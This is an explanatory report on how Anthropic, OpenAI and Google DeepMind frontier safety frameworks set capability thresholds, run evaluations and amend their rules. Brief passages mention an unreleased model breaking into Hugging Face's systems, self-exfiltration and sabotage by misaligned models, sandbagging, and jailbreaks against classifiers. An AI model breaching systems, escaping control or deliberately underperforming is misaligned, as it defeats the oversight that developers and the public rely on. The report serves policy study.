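# What putting frontier safety frameworks into practice revealed about their hidden assumptions

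## How a frontier safety framework is meant to work

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which an AI developer links dangerous capabilities in its models to the protections it will put in place. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These policies concentrate on the worst outcomes. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

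The companies wrote their rules for models that did not exist yet. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it recalled that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now browse the web, run code and use computers. OpenAI similarly describes its framework as a guide for noticing progress early and planning a response. By late 2026, models had reached capabilities the rules anticipated. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed one of its models at its framework's highest level for the first time, in cybersecurity. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed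 in current models.

### The if-then commitment

The early frameworks centre on an if-then commitment, a promise that stated protections will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a strict form of this commitment, under which the company will not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk below acceptable levels.

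In 2023 nobody knew when a model would be able to help someone build a weapon, and strict safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. The conditional form let a developer commit to safeguards in advance but put off adopting them until its tests showed the need. Anthropic sorted its protections into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a capability threshold was supposed to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3.

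### One case from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a new model, Heron. Heron and its scores are invented; the steps come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework.

The developer sets the threshold before the model exists. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The help must go beyond what the same person could have managed with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not count. The threshold is based on a threat model, which is an account of how the harm would come about. In Heron's case, the developer has in mind a biology graduate who knows which pathogen to make but keeps failing at the laboratory work.

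To evaluate Heron, the developer's staff then make a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, since refusals would hide what the model knows. They run it at its highest settings with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Elicitation is the testers' term for this effort to bring out a model's full ability. The automated tests follow the stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. For each test, the company has already set a score that would suggest Heron may have reached the threshold. On laboratory troubleshooting, that score is 60 percent, and Heron gets 71 percent.

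The staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that Heron has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which gathers slower and more expensive evidence, such as probing by human experts or a trial in a real laboratory. The group asks for a laboratory trial, in which novices working on a harmless stand-in organism get further with Heron than with a search engine. It then concludes that Heron has High capability.

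The company must now keep the second half of its promise. For each way Heron could lead to the harm, the staff name a safeguard, a measure of how well it works, and the score it must reach. To stop people who simply ask for dangerous content, they install a blocking classifier, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks such content. Some people will rephrase a request until one version gets through, which is called a jailbreak, so the company pays outsiders to attack the classifier for several weeks and retrains it on whatever works. To prevent theft of the weights, the files that make up the trained model, it restricts who can access them. It reports the measurements, the known weaknesses and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

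The advisory group reads this second report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose other conditions. The company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Heron goes on sale with the classifier switched on, while a few vetted laboratories get a version that blocks less. If the classifier had failed its tests, Heron would not have gone on sale, though staff could have kept using and improving it. At the High level in biology, OpenAI requires the safeguards against misuse only for external release, but the security controls apply earlier.

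OpenAI's second level, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. At this level, protections must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out these protections when it wrote version 2 of its framework, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

A real release in September 2026 followed much the same course as Heron's. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic released Fable to everyone,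 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and kept the less restricted Mythos for vetted users. It did the same with the next pair in November, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. The clear result of the laboratory trial in the Heron story is too tidy, however. Anthropic said in September that it was somewhat uncertain about its judgment on biological risk.

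### The working parts

Releasing Heron required thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and people with the authority to decide. A framework also needs a testing schedule and an amendment procedure.

Developers test a model repeatedly because its abilities grow during training and afterwards, so a single test before release could come too late. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic at first tested at least every three months. In October 2024 it moved to a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its main training.

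At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the final decision on whether to go ahead ordinarily lies with executives who are also responsible for the product's commercial success. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership approves or rejects it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve it explicitly only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

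The same executives can start a change to the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give outsiders advance notice, and it can amend a threshold while a model is approaching that threshold. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

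California's SB 53 now legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both companies address the law in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### The main versions

- September 19, 2023: Anthropic's RSP 1.0.
- December 18, 2023: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, each on a scale from low to critical.
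- May 2024: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.
- October 15, 2024: RSP 2.0. Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- April 15, 2025: Preparedness Framework version 2. OpenAI removed persuasion, made AI self-improvement a category of its own, and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its day-to-day work.
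- September 22, 2025: an update in which Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels, its term for thresholds. Version 3.1 followed on April 17, 2026 and added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.
- February 24, 2026: RSP 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic introduced periodic Risk Reports on all its models and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.
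- July 8, 2026: RSP 3.4, the fifth edition in under five months.

Version 3.4 appears to have still been in force in mid-November 2026, when Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page later than an August Risk Report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a wider tightening as its models approached or crossed thresholds it first set out in 2023. Two weeks later, it was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra.

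### What Anthropic hoped for in 2023

Anthropic published its policy instead of keeping it private because it wanted the policy to affect more than its own models. In February 2026, it described four mechanisms it had counted on to achieve this.

Frontier safety frameworks were meant to create pressure inside the company. If staff had to treat a safeguard as a requirement for launching a model, and in some cases for training it, a large and growing organisation would take the work seriously and finish it sooner. The frameworks were also meant to encourage rivals to publish similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look more responsible.

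The remaining two depended on persuasion. Anthropic expected that crossing a threshold would be a public event. It would apply its own safeguards, then use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to do the same, building agreement about the risks. It also foresaw that some later safeguards, such as keeping a hostile state from misusing a model, would be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped that by the time those safeguards were required, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

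Anthropic reported success with its first two hopes for the policy and disappointment with the others. It credits the policy with pushing it to build the classifiers behind its ASL-3 protections, which it switched on in May 2025. Agreement about risks mostly did not form, partly because Anthropic itself was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments also moved slowly. Anthropic made this assessment of its own work, using a list of hopes that it wrote out in this form two and a half years after introducing the policy.

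The claim that rivals imitated Anthropic does have support from outside the company. OpenAI's 2023 text acknowledges other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", and in 2025 OpenAI noted that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI followed Anthropic after three months and Google DeepMind after eight, so Anthropic's statement that both followed "within a few months" fits OpenAI better. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way companies come under pressure to imitate a rival. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

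### Hidden assumptions, acknowledged gaps and breaches

A hidden assumption is an unstated condition that a rule needs in order to work. In the Heron story, a rule of the form "if High capability, then safeguards before release" depends on several. The laboratory trial has to produce a conclusive result before a better model makes that result obsolete. The classifier has to run on every route customers use to reach the model. A single company has to be able to build the protections.

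Under its first policy, Anthropic wanted its evaluations to leave a sixfold buffer of further scaling between the model being tested and the danger point. In an October 2024 review, preserved in its log of policy changes, the company conceded that staff had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that its techniques could not confidently predict what larger models would be able to do. The rule depended on a science of such forecasting that did not exist.

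The same review includes a case closer to a plain breach, in which Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The staff could have met the deadline, although the company also called its definition of the interval ambiguous. A company can fix a breach like this by following the rule, but Anthropic had to change the sixfold buffer requirement because its staff could not have met it however diligently they worked.

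An acknowledged gap is one that a company discloses in its own framework, so critics may object to it but cannot claim to have discovered it. Anthropic intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what safeguards such distant models would need. OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative in its 2023 framework.

An assumption is "hidden" here if the framework's text does not state it, even if staff were aware of it. They may have left it out for brevity or because they expected to amend the rule in time. An openly acknowledged gap can also rest on a hidden assumption. Anthropic announced the gap above ASL-3 but planned to fill it once it better understood what more capable models would involve. That plan works only if the understanding comes before the models do.

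## Capability thresholds and the difficulty of defining them

A capability threshold works only if its wording still distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones years after a developer wrote it. Anthropic has had the most trouble with this. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and over the next 21 months it changed the wording four times. This problem is separate from inconclusive test results, because even testers who could measure a model's abilities perfectly would need to know which abilities count.

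### Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. Roughly, such a model could copy itself onto other computers, get the resources to keep running, and cope with obstacles without human help. Anthropic tested for this capability with placeholder tasks, and its benchmark was work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

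A year later, Anthropic decided that models with these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better. The threshold was therefore a stopgap, although the 2023 text presented it as part of a firm if-then commitment.

Version 2.0 of the policy therefore turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic has to evaluate the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not have to put them in place. This avoids burdening users with protections against a danger that the company no longer sees at that level. It also means that Anthropic decides whether the safeguards are needed after seeing the test result, although the original commitment was supposed to settle that in advance.

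OpenAI made a similar move six months later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) places autonomous replication among its "research categories", areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. Anthropic's 2026 table of thresholds has no row for autonomous replication. However, the company's August 2026 Risk Report still lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

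### From entry-level work to the pace of progress

Anthropic added the automated-research threshold to its policy in the same edition in which it demoted autonomous replication. The threshold applied to AI systems that can "significantly advance" AI development. Anthropic worried that such systems could bring rapid, unpredictable progress that would outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

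The word "significantly" left a lot open to interpretation. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. The two levels use different kinds of measure. In the same version, Anthropic dropped its plan to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, having concluded that thresholds do not naturally fall into neat levels.

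The entry-level wording lasted less than a year. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced its whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no entry-level threshold. Its single threshold for automated research is met if a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

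A model that crossed the entry-level threshold would also have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and how it had reduced them. In version 3.0, a separate threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" took over this role. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Anthropic heads this column of its table "Capability or usage threshold", and the inclusion of usage is a real change. Two companies could have identical models and only one of them meet the threshold, because only one had given its model access to the systems that train its successors.

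The research threshold covers AI that automates research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. It considers this field easier to assess and thinks current models are likely to be strong in it. It also expects that faster AI progress would quickly bring on the other dangers anyway.

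### One sentence with two meanings

After version 3.0 came out, readers told Anthropic that the "compress two years" clause was unclear, which they could see from the text alone. It could mean that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or that AI doubles researchers' productivity, which is a much easier target. Anthropic meant the first, and corrected the clause less than six weeks after the release.

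The correction came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which gives two routes to the threshold. The simpler one is substitution: Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
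- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continued, it could lead to even greater acceleration.

On its website, Anthropic described this as a minor update that did not significantly change the substance. But in the policy's changelog, the company acknowledged "some substantive changes" to fit the wording to its intent. The changelog seems more accurate, for two reasons.

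Version 3.0 defined the threshold by what a single model could do, whereas the acceleration route in 3.1 concerns a trend across many models. A company can therefore cross the threshold even if none of its models has, as happened in November 2026. Zinner notes that Anthropic reported meeting the threshold in a filing dated one day after its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the company judged that the model itself had not met it. These judgments are consistent because the filing concerned the trend across models and the card concerned a single model.

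Version 3.1 also uses a different baseline. It replaces the years 2018 to 2024, a fixed period that anyone can study, with the progress Anthropic would expect to make without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate because Anthropic's researchers do use AI, so the company has to estimate it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

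The words "or expect" make the rule more cautious. Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind them is already finished. A company that waited for the scores would therefore set its safeguards for a slower pace than its current one. Anthropic relied on these words when it reported in November that it had met the threshold. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observation, and Anthropic has not named the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects from them.

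### Why double means 81-fold

Version 3.1 also included a numerical example, which Anthropic has kept in later versions. AI progress compounds, so doubling it does not mean doubling the yearly figure.

Suppose that in a normal year the computation used for training grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computation. Two years at this pace have the effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Doubled progress means making two normal years' progress in one, so the yearly figure must rise from 9-fold to about 81-fold.

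Doubling the 9 gives 18-fold, which is far too low. At the normal pace, a developer reaches 18-fold after about 16 months, so reaching it in 12 is a speed-up of roughly a third.

The same arithmetic shows that doubling researchers' productivity would not by itself double the rate of progress. If AI tools let researchers get twice as much done, and algorithms then advance at twice their old pace, algorithms improve 9-fold in a year. If computation still grows 3-fold, the total is 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold without faster growth in computation, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their normal pace. Assuming that algorithms would advance twice as fast is generous, because research also needs chips for experiments, and having twice as many ideas does not give a researcher twice as many chips. Anthropic notes in a footnote that doubling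 the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Even a rule stated this exactly can be disputed near the threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version, but no one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models at the time was low. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in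 2027*.

### When progress holds steady

In July 2026, Anthropic changed the clause again because of a hypothetical case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools contribute enormously to progress but overall progress is constant or even slowing down.

A company could meet the main condition in version 3.1 without its progress speeding up at all. Suppose the easy discoveries run out, so that progress without AI tools would drop from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. Two years at 3-fold would also give 9-fold (3 × 3), so the company is making twice the progress it would make without AI, which meets the condition.

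Anthropic decided that this should not count. Under version 3.4 it also compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. In the example that pace was 9-fold, so the company would again have to reach about 81-fold. Anthropic also tightened the last condition. A continued trend must now seem "likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where before it was enough that it "could". The company reasons that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the best forecast may be that they will continue to do so. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each round speeds up the next, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

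The new wording describes runaway progress better because it adds an actual record, the fastest pace so far, to the estimate of what would have happened without AI. But acceleration is not the only reason to care about automated research. In its own share filing, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, until people find those processes difficult to understand or control. The company in the example, with half its progress due to AI, would face this danger too while remaining below the threshold.

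### Novel weapons: from helping to substituting

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The novel-weapons threshold has a shorter but more contested history. In March 2025, it covered a model that could substantially improve what a moderately resourced state programme can develop. In February 2026, the company widened it from states to threat actors generally. Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed several parts of the definition at once.

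| | February 2026 (version 3.0) | Since May 2026 (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Functionally substitutes for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
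| Possible damage | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The experts Anthropic has in mind number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. A model meets the new definition if it lets a team get from design to deployment without recruiting one of them.

The new definition requires a model to give more help than the old one did, but it sets a lower threshold for damage. A model that halves the time a team needs at every stage, but only if a leading specialist already directs the work, would meet the old standard of "significantly help". It would not meet the new standard of "functionally substitute", because the team still needs the specialist. However, the new definition covers a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one required something far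 worse. The rewrite was therefore not simply a loosening, although the change in the kind of help is probably more important in practice.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift (help beyond what people could manage otherwise) to the relevant threat actors, and that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old February wording, the first of these conclusions sounds very much like crossing the threshold. It does not prove that the models crossed it, because the old definition also required the help to lead towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic would have had a much harder time explaining why the old threshold did not apply.

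If a model crosses the threshold, the consequences for Anthropic are fairly limited. The company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on them. It recommends a more demanding response for the whole industry but does not promise to carry it out alone. That response would probably include security at about the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse a model or steal it.

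### Thresholds that move as models approach

A company invites suspicion when it sets a threshold and then, as its models get close, finds that the threshold was in the wrong place. thezvi now expects that if a leading lab's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. thezvi would prefer labs to honour a threshold even when they believe the case should not count. Staff in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons not to count it, and committing in advance was supposed to protect against that.

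thezvi does not want thresholds to be unchangeable, and the reason is a good one. If a company can never relax a rule, it will never dare to write a strict one. The complaint is that companies set the bar for changing rules too low, above all when a model is about to trigger them. On the substance, thezvi thinks the new research wording is fine, if harder to parse. The weapons wording is more of a worry because it looks at only one path, the replacement of scarce experts. As a main scenario this is reasonable, but a model might make a novel weapon possible in some other way.

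Anthropic explains the new weapons threshold briefly, writing in its log that the wording will "better track the threat model of concern". A real argument supports the change. If scarce expertise is what stops most groups from developing a novel weapon, the danger rises most when a model supplies that expertise, and much less when it only saves experts some time. "Significantly help" is also vague enough that it might cover a good search engine. But the log does not include this argument, or an example of a model that the old wording would have misclassified. Without such an example, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company learned something about the threat or about its own models.

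The research threshold fits the suspicion less well. Anthropic made it harder to cross on July 8, 2026, one week before the date when METR thinks the company may have crossed it. If Anthropic wanted to avoid reaching the threshold, the change failed, because the company reported in November that it had met the stricter version. The report had milder consequences than it might have had, since version 3 of the policy does not require an unconditional pause at this point. Still, the case fits another part of thezvi's view of the labs. When a model is plainly risky but technically below a threshold, thezvi expects the lab to act as though the model had crossed it.

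### OpenAI removes levels and a category

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four categories of risk with four levels each, so the company had to define sixteen levels. In April 2025 it dropped Low and Medium and kept only High and Critical, because it wanted each level to correspond to something the company has to do. High now covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers models that could open up unprecedented ones.

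Removing the lower levels is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with less information. A rating of "medium" gave the public a rough idea of how far a model had come, even if it changed nothing inside OpenAI. Now a model is either High or not, and readers have to work out from the detailed test results how close it is to High. OpenAI could instead have kept the lower levels and attached requirements to them. Anthropic says of its own research threshold that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for milder protections.

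OpenAI changed the categories based on new criteria. A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research categories, along with long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

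OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed. The last is the most likely, since propaganda tends to work gradually and people can counter it.

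The argument for removing persuasion is that a framework about mass death and enormous economic damage loses its force if it covers every serious misuse of AI, and that a persuasion threshold would have been especially hard to define. The argument against is that the replacements, a behaviour guide, a usage rule and an investigations team, all deal with what models and users do. None of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add protections, so it could release a far more persuasive model without crossing any line. If the difficulty was measurement, OpenAI could have put persuasion in the research categories it had just created for risks that are hard to measure. The harm may also not always be reversible, because an election usually can't be held again even if voters later change their minds about a false story.

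## Evaluations that could not settle whether a threshold was crossed

Companies wrote their early frameworks on the assumption that tests would show whether a model had reached a threshold. In February 2026, after more than two years of testing, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

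### The logic of ruling out

Companies can't directly test whether a model would enable a novice to build a biological weapon, so testers choose an easier task that any model with that dangerous capability should be able to do. If a model fails, they can rule out with enough confidence that it has reached the threshold. If it passes, they learn much less, because many harmless models can also do the easier task.

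A model's failure on a test shows that it lacks a dangerous capability only if two conditions hold. First, the model must have done its best, which depends on good elicitation. Anthropic admitted that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, so they may have understated what its models could do. Second, the test must be one that a dangerous model would pass. A capable model can fail if the grading is poor.

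Even a good test of this kind can rule out a dangerous capability only while models are weak enough to fail it. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the developer loses its evidence that they are below the threshold just when it has to decide about stronger safeguards. A framework that relies on ruling out capabilities therefore assumes that harder tests will be ready by the time models pass the easy ones. Harder tests are slower and more expensive, and in biology they also come closer to the experiment nobody can run.

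### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to argue strongly that it is high.

The results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, show what this looks like. All three tests concern known biological weapons.

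| Test | Level Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks on acquiring a pathogen from start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the average score of human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past manufacturers' safety screening and assembles into a virus | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

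The model scored more than twice as high as the experts on the image questions, but answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus. It fell far short on the DNA test, which Anthropic finds only slightly reassuring. The automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not, so failing the test does not rule out much. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

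From these results and the rest of its biology testing, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons. In the document's opening summary, the company states more firmly that it judges the model to have these capabilities. The detailed text explains the difference. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold, and it conservatively treats its recent models as if they did.

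### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic first acted on this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the main numbers, which come from a controlled trial. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the other participants had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

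The control group scored 25 percent and participants with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the control score. Anthropic had decided that a score 2.8 times the control would call for ASL-3, so on a literal reading Opus 4 had not reached that level. All the participants also made critical errors, so none of their plans would have worked as written.

However, the score of 63 percent had a margin of 13 points either way, giving a range of 50 to 76 percent. A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent (2.8 × 25), which falls within that range, so the trial was consistent with a model on either side of the line. Participants using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, with a margin of 11 points. Even the top of that range, 53 percent, is only about 2.1 times the control score. The figures support treating the two models differently, as Anthropic did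 when it was comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 but no longer comfortable doing so for Opus 4.

The trial is better evidence than a set of exam questions because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. But it measured written plans, and it's unclear how a plan with a critical error would turn out in the laboratory. The error might end the attempt, or the plan's author might notice it and ask the model how to fix it. Anthropic also had Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience question its models at length over three days. The staff noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but that doesn't establish whether a novice could complete all of it.

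### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic then supported what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial, in which participants handle real biological materials. It describes the results as ambiguous. Its announcement does not give the trial's design, number of participants, duration or numerical results, so readers can't tell whether the trial found a small effect or had too few participants to detect one.

Anthropic says such trials are of limited use to it because they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Between February and September 2026, it introduced Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, or roughly one major model every two months. A laboratory trial needs volunteers, a safe facility, and time for cells to grow, for people to repeat failed steps and for analysis. The organisers also have to choose one model at the start and keep to it,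 so that every participant gets the same help.

The frameworks asked for evidence that the model a company was about to release had not crossed a threshold, and a slow trial can hardly ever provide that, though it can still show that a threshold has been crossed. If an older model helped novices a great deal, nobody would need to repeat the trial, because the newer models would almost certainly help at least as much. But if the older model helped very little, the result would be almost no evidence about its successors.

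### Experts and novel weapons

For novel weapons, the threshold depends on whether a model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and quick tests help even less. Anthropic relied mostly on people's opinions of Mythos 5.1. Outside experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, which means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

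Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

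That result looks a lot like a model substituting for scarce expertise, and it is probably the most worrying one in the September document. But it doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed. Every team had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and did not measure how much the model contributed. Specialists in plant disease are also much easier to find than the few experts the threshold is about.

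Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because of weaknesses its testers repeatedly found. The model rarely produced new ideas, tended to accept whatever framing a user gave it, and made over-optimistic plans whose mistakes only an expert would catch. This reasoning is plausible, but the testers used a version trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the model it released. The company said this modestly reduced its confidence.

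### From test scores to staff opinion

Anthropic at first used evaluation scores to argue that its models were below the automated-research threshold, but it ended up relying largely on what its own staff thought. The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 shows this change. When that model was released in February 2026, the company's policy still had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher.

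Anthropic had a suite of automated tasks based partly on its researchers' past projects. The suite's designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another suite, in which models improve machine-learning code and train smaller models, it achieved the maximum score or nearly so on most tasks. It did less well on the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, solving about 21 of 45.

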